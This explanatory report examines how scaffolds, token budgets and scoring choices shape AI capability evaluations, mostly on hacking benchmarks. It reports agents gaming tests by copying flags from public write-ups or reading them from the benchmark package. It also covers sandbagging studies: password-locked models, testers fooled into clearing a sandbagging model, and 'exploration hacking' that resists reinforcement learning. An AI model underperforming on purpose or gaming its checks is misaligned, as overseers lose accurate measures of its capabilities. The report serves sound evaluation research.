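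A scaffold can also change the task just by what it emphasises. In another experiment, Gringras varied how strongly a review step warned the model about bias. The strongest warning lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points. Models tended to answer that a question couldn't be settled even when the passage contained the answer. A security scaffold that repeatedly warns against false alarms might similarly make a model dismiss real vulnerabilities.

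### When the agent doesn't know what it can do

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 44 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. In the OpenClaw scaffold, the models succeeded in 0 to 8% of runs on ordinary tasks without guidance on how to use the services. With written instructions for each service and a short list of general rules, they succeeded in 39 to 63%.

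Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor" rather than a capability floor, and the transcripts support this. Depending on the model, 39 to 65% of the unguided runs ended within three steps. One model wrote that it had no access to email, although the tools it needed were on the computer. Others made up commands. With full guidance, at most 7% of runs ended this early. Li and colleagues refined their guidance on the same tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones, but it is far too large to come from that refinement alone.

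Some scaffolds supply this kind of information without the evaluator noticing. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 1% of unguided runs with OpenClaw and 30% with Codex, which has built-in tool definitions. With full guidance, the two scaffolds' success rates were within six percentage points of each other. An evaluator who compared them only without guidance could have mistaken the effect of missing information for a major difference in design.

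Missing information can also make an agent look safe. The benchmark includes 24 tasks that tempt the agent to do harm, for example by forwarding confidential files. In OpenClaw, unguided agents took harmful actions in 0 to 4% of runs, and guided agents in 7 to 23%. Most of the unguided agents couldn't find the tools they would have needed to cause harm.

### When the higher score came from a shortcut

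If a component stops an agent from cheating, the lower score is the more accurate one. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested an agent called D-CIPHER on 180 tasks from past university hacking competitions. Many of these tasks have public solutions that models could have seen in training. The paper added an instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" or direct information about the task. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of tasks solved in three attempts fell from 49 to 35 out of 360.

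They attribute the loss mainly to the agent no longer recalling known solutions. But read literally, the instruction also forbids the general security knowledge that a real attacker would use, so some of the 14 lost tasks may reflect lost ability. The drop could also be due to chance. A test that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, although a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result.

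Web search had the opposite effect, raising D-CIPHER's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, or 62 more solved tasks across three models. Lee and colleagues found 63 cases where the agent copied a flag from a public source and eight where it followed a published solution. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Copying could account for most of the gain, so if an evaluator blocked these sources, the score would probably drop a lot even though the agent was no worse at hacking.

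Lee and colleagues suggest testing agents in live competitions, whose solutions aren't public yet. Six combinations of model and agent averaged 6.3% in live competitions and 14.4% on the old tasks. Some of this gap may be due to differences in difficulty, which is hard to match between competitions.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for tracing where each flag came from. The software breaks a transcript into steps and labels each with a stage of an attack. It finds the first step that really exploits the target and the first place where the flag appears. If the exploit comes first, the agent has earned the flag.

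They applied this method to 1,435 attempts by six models on tasks from four benchmarks. Of the 1,056 flags that the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an executed attack and 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers could verify. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. Public solutions were a minor cause, since only 17 of these unsupported flags came from memory or an outside source. Another 151 were exposed somewhere the agent could read them.

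The unsupported share was highest on Cybench, at 31%. All six models recovered the flag for its hardest task, but the environment exposed the flag and none carried out the intended attack. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target because of a network fault, and instead copied the flag from the organisers' public write-up, which it had found. The run was recorded as a success, though the fault should have invalidated it.

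Simple filters don't catch these cases. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looks for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. Their method uses two AI judges that follow the steps in order. Security researchers rechecked a tenth of the results and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had earned its flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had shown no exploit.

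### Refusals, limits and scoring errors

Text that a scaffold displays can lead a model to refuse a task. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs of Li and colleagues' office tasks after a tool warned that authentication was off. The same warning appeared in Codex, but GPT-5.4 continued, and its average score was 0.80, compared with 0.10 in OpenClaw. Neither score is a good measure of what GPT-5.4 could do in OpenClaw without the warning.

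Refusals probably matter more when the task is harmful. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. Changing the scaffold can therefore raise or lower a score by changing how often the model refuses, even if its skill stays the same.

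Limits on money and time also end many runs early. Lee and colleagues' logs cover 3,024 attempts by two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on the old competition tasks, of which 158 succeeded. Of the rest, 870 hung, 700 ended when the agent gave up, and 1,296 reached the spending limit of about $3. That limit ended 58% of EnIGMA's failed attempts but only 34% of D-CIPHER's. A higher limit would probably help EnIGMA more, so the gap between the two agents depends partly on the spending limit.

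In many of the runs that hung, the agent had opened a program that waited for input or started a script that never finished. These are real failures of the agent as built, but an attacker could prevent many of them by adding a time limit to each command.

Guidance, like extra reasoning effort, can make more runs time out even when it helps. In OpenClaw, guidance raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 8% to 58%, but the share of runs that timed out also rose from 6% to 30%.

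Scoring software can introduce errors, especially if a scaffold makes answers longer or changes their layout. While testing some widely used agent frameworks, Gringras read the responses next to their scores and found that a text-matching bug had created a false gap of 48 points on questions about AI facts. Gringras also found that detecting refusals with a keyword search instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

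How an evaluator scores unreadable answers can determine whether a small effect appears as a drop or a gain. On the multiple-choice questions, the simple tool loop lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if Gringras left them out. Mislabelled responses are a more basic error. Gringras excluded 2,000 that were labelled as Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

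### A diagnostic sequence

The easiest checks use records from the original test. An evaluator can first confirm from the logs that both scaffolds called the same model and that the component did something on the tasks whose outcomes changed. The evaluator can then rescore a sample of answers by hand and compare the exact text the model received with and without the component.

The evaluator should then read transcripts in pairs, starting with tasks that the agent solved without the component but failed with it. They should also read some pairs where the agent succeeded only with the component and some where it succeeded both times, because a shortcut or an exposed flag shows up only in successful runs. The table lists what to look for and which rerun would test each explanation.

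| Possible cause | Signs in the records | What to run | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring error | Correct answers marked wrong, unreadable answers | A second scoring method on the saved answers | The gap closes with no new runs |
| Changed question | Options, files or instructions missing from some prompts | The same component with the missing text restored | The lost tasks come back |
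| Missing information | Early stops, invented commands, requests for help | Both scaffolds with instructions for every tool | The weaker scaffold gains more |
| Shortcut | A flag that appears before any attack, visits to published solutions | New tasks, with no exposed flags or public solutions | The gap closes because the higher score falls |
| Refusal | Objections to the task, or a warning just before the agent stops | A helpful-only model, or the same model without the warning | The agent attempts the tasks and solves them |
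| Exhausted budget | Runs cut off while still making progress, commands that hang | Both scaffolds with higher limits | The gap shrinks as the limit rises |
| Chance | Tasks that change in both directions | Both scaffolds again, unchanged, and on more tasks | The gap disappears or changes direction |

Most repairs need testing in both scaffolds, because a change that helps one may help the other just as much. Suppose an agent scores 30% without a component and 20% with it. If doubling the time limit changes these scores to 36% and 35%, the limit caused most of the gap. If they become 36% and 26%, more time helped both versions equally, so the limit doesn't explain the gap.

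It also helps to make one repair at a time, since a run with three repairs can't show which of them mattered. The final comparison should include all the repairs and use new tasks, because a repair may work only on the tasks that revealed the problem. If the component still lowers the score in a large enough test, the drop is probably real for that model and scaffold. These checks could still miss a model that underperforms on purpose, because its transcripts may look like those of a model that tried and failed.

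The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o did worse in Cybench's live terminal because it sent commands without a newline. An evaluator could test this by having the scaffold press Enter after every command and giving each task many more attempts. If GPT-4o then solves the tasks it had lost, it could do the hacking and was failing at the interface. If the terminal no longer sits idle but the score stays low, the cause is something else, perhaps the extra work of managing a live session. And if GPT-4o often solves only four or five tasks when rerun in the structured shell, there may have been no real drop.

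## How far below a model's real ability have tests fallen?

Some early hacking tests missed most of what a model could do. On InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students, GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles in a simple scaffold with one attempt at each, and 79 in a better scaffold with five attempts at each. Few measured gaps are this large, and the size of a gap depends on how poor the first test was as well as how much more the model could do.

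### The InterCode-CTF results

The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that an agent using GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, which suggested the model had little ability to break into systems. That September, the EnIGMA agent solved 72 of 100 with an elaborate scaffold that let the model operate interactive programs.

In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported that a much simpler agent, built at Palisade Research, solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The agent alternates between reasoning and acting for up to 30 turns. Just before turn 12, a second model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes a plan. The agent gets five attempts at each task.

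The rise from 24 of 81 to 81 of 85 doesn't show how far DeepMind underestimated Gemini 1.0, because the model, the task list, the number of attempts and the scaffold all changed. Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so their results can't show how Gemini would have done in the better scaffold, but they do allow a rough breakdown for GPT-4o.

The newer model explains little of the rise. In the original scaffold, with one attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%), about the same as Gemini's 30% and below the older GPT-4's 40%. The agent solved 81 tasks when o1-preview wrote the plan, only two more than when GPT-4o wrote its own.

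The excluded tasks matter much more for the comparison with EnIGMA than for the one with Gemini, because DeepMind had excluded a similar set. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 12 tasks that needed internet resources no longer available, two that needed vision and one whose website had changed. If the agent had failed all 15, it would have scored 81 out of 100, and its lead over EnIGMA would have been nine percentage points instead of 23.

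With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks when it had one attempt at each and 43 when it had ten, a gain of 17 from repeated attempts. The improved scaffold added another 36, for a total of 79, even though the agent had only five attempts at each task.

The original scaffold gave the model only ten actions, showed it only the last five steps, and cut each command's output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues kept the full history, allowed longer outputs and more turns, and installed security software the model had tried to use. They also switched on structured output, which makes a model fill in fixed fields so its commands have a valid format.

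To see which changes mattered, they altered the best agent one setting at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 |
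| GPT-4o mini takes the actions instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Most of these losses are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the command format, which has nothing to do with hacking skill, caused the largest loss of any scaffold change. Using a weaker model caused the largest loss overall, but GPT-4o mini still solved 71 tasks with o1-preview's plans, compared with the 43 that GPT-4o solved in the original scaffold with twice as many attempts.

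Turtayev and colleagues built a more sophisticated search agent, called "tree of thoughts", that proposed five actions at each step, tried each in a reset copy of the environment, and kept the two most promising. They hoped it would solve the last few tasks, but it did no better than the simple loop with a plan. They found that extra attempts with the simple loop worked better.

Part of the 95% may come from memory, because the puzzles and their solutions were public. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. In another run, the agent produced a flag from a different puzzle. The researchers suspect that the training data included some of the benchmark. But GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 26 tasks, so memory can explain much of its gain only if the better scaffold also helped it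 recall answers.

They also tuned the agent on the tasks they used to score it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new puzzles. Even so, the gain took only weeks of work with well-known techniques, and a determined attacker could have done the same.

Turtayev and colleagues were inspired by Project Naptime, an agent that Google's Project Zero security team built in 2024. With a better agent and repeated attempts, Project Zero raised language models' scores on a set of security tests published by Meta from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, a common memory flaw, and from 24% to 76% on harder memory-corruption tasks. The low scores Meta originally reported had helped create the impression that leading models couldn't do this kind of work.

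### Smaller gains from a better start

Tests may understate a model's ability by much less when testers start with a competent scaffold. In 2024, METR measured two ways of improving GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. It first kept a basic scaffold fixed and compared the raw model, which had learned only to predict text, with the version OpenAI released in June 2023 after further training. The further training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to 30%.

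METR then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts, added tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one that a trained rating model preferred. This raised the success rate by another 8 points, to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. By comparison, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold helped about as much as OpenAI's training had. **On these tasks, the next model mattered about three times as much as METR's work on the scaffold.**

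The 26-point estimate may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also had limited access to the model and left out several obvious techniques, so the 8-point estimate may be too low. The tasks weren't specifically dangerous ones, and a developer might have left more room for improvement on those.

The contrast with InterCode-CTF is probably due largely to the agent METR started with. That basic agent could run shell commands and Python, and each run was allowed 500,000 tokens, about ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse with the same model. If METR had started with one of those, it would have measured a larger gap without learning anything new about GPT-4.

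METR's 2026 comparison with Claude Code and Codex supports this, since neither product clearly beat METR's own scaffolds. Gains from scaffolds may also shrink over time, because developers now train models heavily on agent tasks, and this training brings out abilities that once needed careful prompting. This argument is strongest for tasks like those in training, such as fixing code when a program can check the fix, and weaker for long, messy tasks where success is hard to score.

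The AI Security Institute's estimate is equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute. Expressing it in compute allows results from different benchmarks to be compared, but the range is too wide to help much in correcting a particular model's score.

### Settings missing from published tests

It is hard to know how many published tests were too weak, because most papers don't describe the set-up in enough detail. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested AI systems in medicine, law, education, programming and science. The full text was available for 4,766. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied, although the figure rose from 0.6% for papers from 2023 to 3% for those from early 2026.

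The models were often out of date too. The typical paper tested a model further behind the best available at the time than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was behind Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate assumes most tests were run 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was only about a third as large. Roughly half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

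A missing setting doesn't prove that a test was weak, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the experiments. They give an illustration in which nine successive downgrades lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%, but they had measurements for only three of the downgrades, and each of those also switched to an older model. The illustration shows how small losses can add up and isn't an estimate of a real gap.

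They also cite METR's 2024 study as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version, but in METR's figures, OpenAI's training had about as large an effect as a new model generation. The scaffold had a smaller effect.

### Scaffolds that models write

Until recently, the effort people put into building a scaffold limited how much of a model's ability a test could show. Models can now do much of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a strong model writes a scaffold for a weaker one. The test questions are about what characters in a story believe or want. The strong model sees 5% of the questions with their answers, writes a scaffold, then revises it after studying the errors. The researchers then run the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

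GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 out of 1 without a scaffold. With the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.76 across 57 scaffolds, all of which raised its score. Scaffolds that it wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22.

However, much of this gain came from ordinary code and fixed rules rather than from GPT-5.4-mini. The best scaffold used them to answer 86% of the questions, and another run used them for every question and still scored 0.88. On one of the four sets of questions, a short program could usually find the answer by checking whether a character had seen something change. The score therefore measures what the builder worked out about the questions as much as what the smaller model can do.

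The distinction matters less for a safety evaluation, because an attacker can also have a strong model write software for a weak one, and the harm is the same whether the software or the weak model did the work. But the method depends on tasks with a regular structure, and hacking targets vary more than these questions did.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that adapts to each target. It first attacks with a minimal scaffold. If it fails, a model summarises the log, identifies what went wrong and scores how close the attack came. The program then produces several revised scaffolds, which can change the overall strategy, the rules for using the terminal, how output is filtered, or a library of attack techniques. These versions attack the same target, and the most promising become the starting point for the next round. The process stops after a success or 16 attempts.

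The fair comparison is with 16 attempts by the original agent. Across four open models and four sets of hacking tasks, the adapting agent solved 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks on average and used 17.5% fewer tokens. Going from four attempts to 16 had added only 1.4 points to the original agent's score. An evaluator who saw that small gain might have mistaken the limit of the original scaffold for the limit of the model.

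One of the targets was a website puzzle that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved. The original agent wasted its whole run trying to forge a cookie. After three rounds of revision, the agent noticed that the site's responses leaked information one piece at a time, extracted the administrator's credentials and solved the puzzle in 18 steps.

Self-improvement can also lower a score. Fan and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.5 with ACE, an existing method that keeps a written playbook of lessons. With 16 attempts and a separate playbook for each target, the agent using ACE solved 54.5% of 33 penetration tests, while the unchanged agent solved 60.6% in the same number of attempts. The difference is only two tasks and could be chance, but it shows that an adaptive scaffold isn't automatically a stronger test.

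### Tests that stop too early

Hacking tests have also underestimated recent models by cutting their runs short. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger limits. In AISI's runs, each attempt could use 50 million tokens, and the scaffold summarised old history so the model could keep going. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

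Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, or approximately

success rate = a + b × log₂(token budget),

where b is the gain from one doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. The pattern makes testing expensive, since each equal gain costs twice as many tokens as the one before. But a single attempt is still cheap for an attacker. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

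AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports the gap in time horizons. AISI's measure requires an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's rate of about half. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14.

AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so a test with a small budget could make a new model look like one from a year earlier. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI puts at 12 hours.

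AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A low fixed token budget therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones, which are often the most relevant to a capability threshold.

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, shows how much a token limit can affect a test's result. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and its progress was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no successes.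 *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no plateau for seven earlier models on AISI's simulated networks.

The same test could also overstate the danger, because the network had no defenders and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that uses more tokens usually takes more actions, which would give a real security team more chances to notice it.

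Larger budgets help on only some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. Agents again had summaries of their older history and many chances to submit an answer. Scores on hacking, research mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual limits, but scores on medical conversations soon levelled off. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

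In the hacking runs, the scaffold also told the agent whether it had succeeded. That feedback is reasonable for a break-in, since attackers usually know when they are inside. It would be harder to justify in a test such as planning a chemical synthesis, where a mistake might not show until much later. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they describe their results as a lower bound on how much ability such methods can draw out.

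### Could a scaffold have matched Claude Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some sceptics replied that older models could do much the same in a good scaffold, a view foxphilip summarises in *5 Takes on Mythos* as "small, open models can do similar things with the right setup". If they are right, earlier tests missed a large amount of dangerous ability in models that anyone could download.

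The evidence on exploiting flaws differs from the evidence on finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Larger token budgets alone seem unlikely to explain this lead. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the same limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

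The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's ability. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

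None of this evidence tests the claim about scaffolds directly. Recognising a flaw is much easier if someone has already picked out the relevant code, but an attacker has to search the whole program. The curl result may show that earlier tools were good, or only that curl had few flaws left. Epoch AI's review doesn't include a direct test, which would give an older model and Mythos the same unexamined software and the same budget, with the best scaffold available for each.

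Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may also depend on how well people guide these models and check their findings. If so, a skilled team could get more from an older model than the model's benchmark scores imply, but the same team would presumably get more from Mythos too.

### Why a gap measured on one model doesn't carry over to another

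Measuring the elicitation gap once and adding it to every later score could produce badly wrong estimates. In Fan and colleagues' results, adapting the scaffold raised scores by an average of 13.6 points, but individual gains ranged from 5 to 39.3. The table shows two of the models on the 33 penetration tests, with up to 16 attempts in each case.

| Model | Original scaffold | Adapting scaffold | Gain |
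|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5% | 60.6% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 63.6% | 39.3 |

DeepSeek solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen in the original scaffold, but Qwen solved one more than DeepSeek in the adapting scaffold. Adding the average gain to Qwen's original score would have underestimated its score in the adapting scaffold by 26 points. Qwen gained only 5 points on a set of real software vulnerabilities when the agent started with a description of the flaw, so its gap on one set of tasks didn't predict its gap on another.

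One reason is that a scaffold repairs particular weaknesses. Structured output helped GPT-4o because that model often misformatted its commands, and a model that already formats them correctly would not benefit. The same help can also hinder a stronger model. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, scaffolds never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on any of the four question sets, but they lowered the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was much stronger to begin with, in nine of 20 cases.

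Scores also have a maximum, so a model that scores 98% can gain at most two points. This partly explains why Qian and colleagues found that the gain from a scaffold was closely related to how far below a perfect score the model had started. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's main hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget would add almost nothing there, but Mythos kept improving with more tokens on The Last Ones.

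AISI also found that newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones did. In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have seemed a waste of money. The gap between tested and real ability measured on last year's model could therefore underestimate the gap for this year's, even if better training has left less for prompts and tools to fix.

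## When do tests that rely on prompting alone give false reassurance?

Better scaffolds and larger budgets raised earlier hacking scores without changing the models' weights. A tester can use a good scaffold and a large budget and still miss an ability that none of the prompts brought out. The low score is then falsely reassuring if somebody later brings out the ability by fine-tuning the model, or if the model shows it in ordinary use.

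A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text it reads. Prompts, notes and tool results change that text, and a scaffold can run many attempts and keep the best one. These methods work well for behaviour that is already fairly likely. But if a model finds the right attack only once in a million attempts, 100 attempts have a 0.01% chance of including it. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to the same text, so it can make a rare behaviour the usual one.

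*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good responses to typical inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill. An ability is hidden from testers if the model possesses it but they don't know a prompt that works. Failing to find one therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. As a naturally occurring example, the paper cites models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

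### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Testers usually can't tell how much an elicitation technique has missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability on purpose. They fine-tuned a strong model on two kinds of example:

- a problem on its own, paired with a weak model's answer
- the same kind of problem with a password before and after it, paired with a strong model's answer

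The resulting password-locked model answers well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates the weak model. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the model's full ability and then measure how much of that ability another technique recovers without the password.

For programming, the researchers locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it imitated the much smaller Pythia-1B. On tasks with long answers, such as code and maths, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives a model less to learn from than a whole solution. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password.

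The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama but never reached its own hidden level of ability. Researchers with only poor examples could still use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, if they could recognise a good answer. This recovered most of the ability as long as the examples weren't too poor. Good examples could also be lacking for a model whose hidden skills exceed those of any person who might write them.

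*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on models of this kind and added a lock that is harder to open. Ordinary locking trains only the model's answers. The new lock uses circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activity so that, without the password, it disrupts the patterns that would lead to a good answer. This lock is probably harder to open because the model still has to process any new prompt through the disrupted patterns, whereas worked examples in a prompt might be enough to make an ordinary locked model stop imitating a weak one.

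Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of locked model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model on code generation. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining techniques helped, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

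The length of the answer may explain why prompting worked on one task and not the other. Suppose a prompt restores an ability only partly, so that the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will answer 95% of one-step questions correctly but complete only about 8% of 50-step tasks, if any error makes the whole task fail. Hacking tasks are much more like the 50-step tasks. Evaluators who confirm that their prompts work on multiple-choice questions may therefore learn little about whether the same prompts work for an agent.

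### Searching without knowing what is hidden

Real testers don't have the password and don't know whether the model is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation as a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other team had to work out which were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. They had up to 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They gave each of the three honest models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

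Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so its mistakes looked natural. The testers tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They expected a sandbagging model's scores to jump unusually. But some unrelated prompts also raised the scores of honest models, sometimes by more than they raised Cedar's. A higher score with a new prompt was therefore poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging.

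In the second phase, the testers could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution raised its scores so much that they identified it as a sandbagger. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. Training on one example would have raised Oak's score on InterCode-CTF by about 35 percentage points, according to a later analysis.

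The training had to match the task, though. Training that only discouraged refusals had no effect on either sandbagging model, and training on examples from other tasks did not work reliably on a model that sandbagged selectively. In a small test, *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability only when the examples included the cue that made the model underperform.

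Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, because it can only reward successes that the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B to avoid succeeding in certain situations. One version normally passed about 65% of the checks on its code but only about 20% when underperforming. Reinforcement learning left the lower score nearly unchanged, but fine-tuning on correct solutions raised it to the normal level in about 100 training steps. If the evaluator has used only reinforcement learning, a score that stays flat under training can therefore be as misleading as one that stays flat under new prompts.

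All these researchers built the underperformance into their models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that underperformance added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove by fine-tuning than underperformance that develops on its own. The experiments are strong evidence that prompting can fail, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning would succeed on a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

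### Standing in for an attacker, or for the model

Whether prompting is enough depends on whose behaviour the test is meant to predict. Clymer separates two cases in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they try to anticipate what the model itself might do in deployment, where conditions may bring out behaviour it didn't show in the test.

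The first case is mostly a comparison of skill and labour. If 100 full-time specialists can't get dangerous results from a model, a lone terrorist with the same access probably can't either. The comparison goes out of date as researchers publish better scaffolds and training methods, so the developer has to repeat the test. It also fails if attackers have access that the specialists lacked.

The second case is harder, because a model might behave one way for even the best testers and another way afterwards. Clymer lists several reasons why even a helpful-only model could underperform:

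- **Sandbagging.** It may do badly on purpose in order to appear safe.
- **Harm aversion.** It may have a remaining reluctance to do dangerous tasks, even though its training rewarded compliance.
- **Human imitation.** It may respond as a person would, not as well as it can.

Prompting is enough only if the developer can show that this list includes every plausible kind of underperformance, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that whatever remains is unlikely. Training can probably remove harm aversion if it includes some dangerous tasks, because the model would show the same reluctance on those tasks. But it may not remove sandbagging, because a model might sandbag only on a few important tests and never during the training meant to remove it. The developer therefore has to show that sandbagging is unlikely in the first place.

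Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. The first has weakened with time. Clymer thought the models of the day could barely reason in this way, but Jang and colleagues found that frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they had enough information about it. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. Jang and colleagues also found that the models' ability to reason this way exceeded their inclination to act on it, which is some reassurance for now.

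The other two are vulnerable to a model like Cedar, whose successes and failures formed a natural pattern because it copied a real weaker model. Trends also help little with a new ability, because nobody knows what score to expect.

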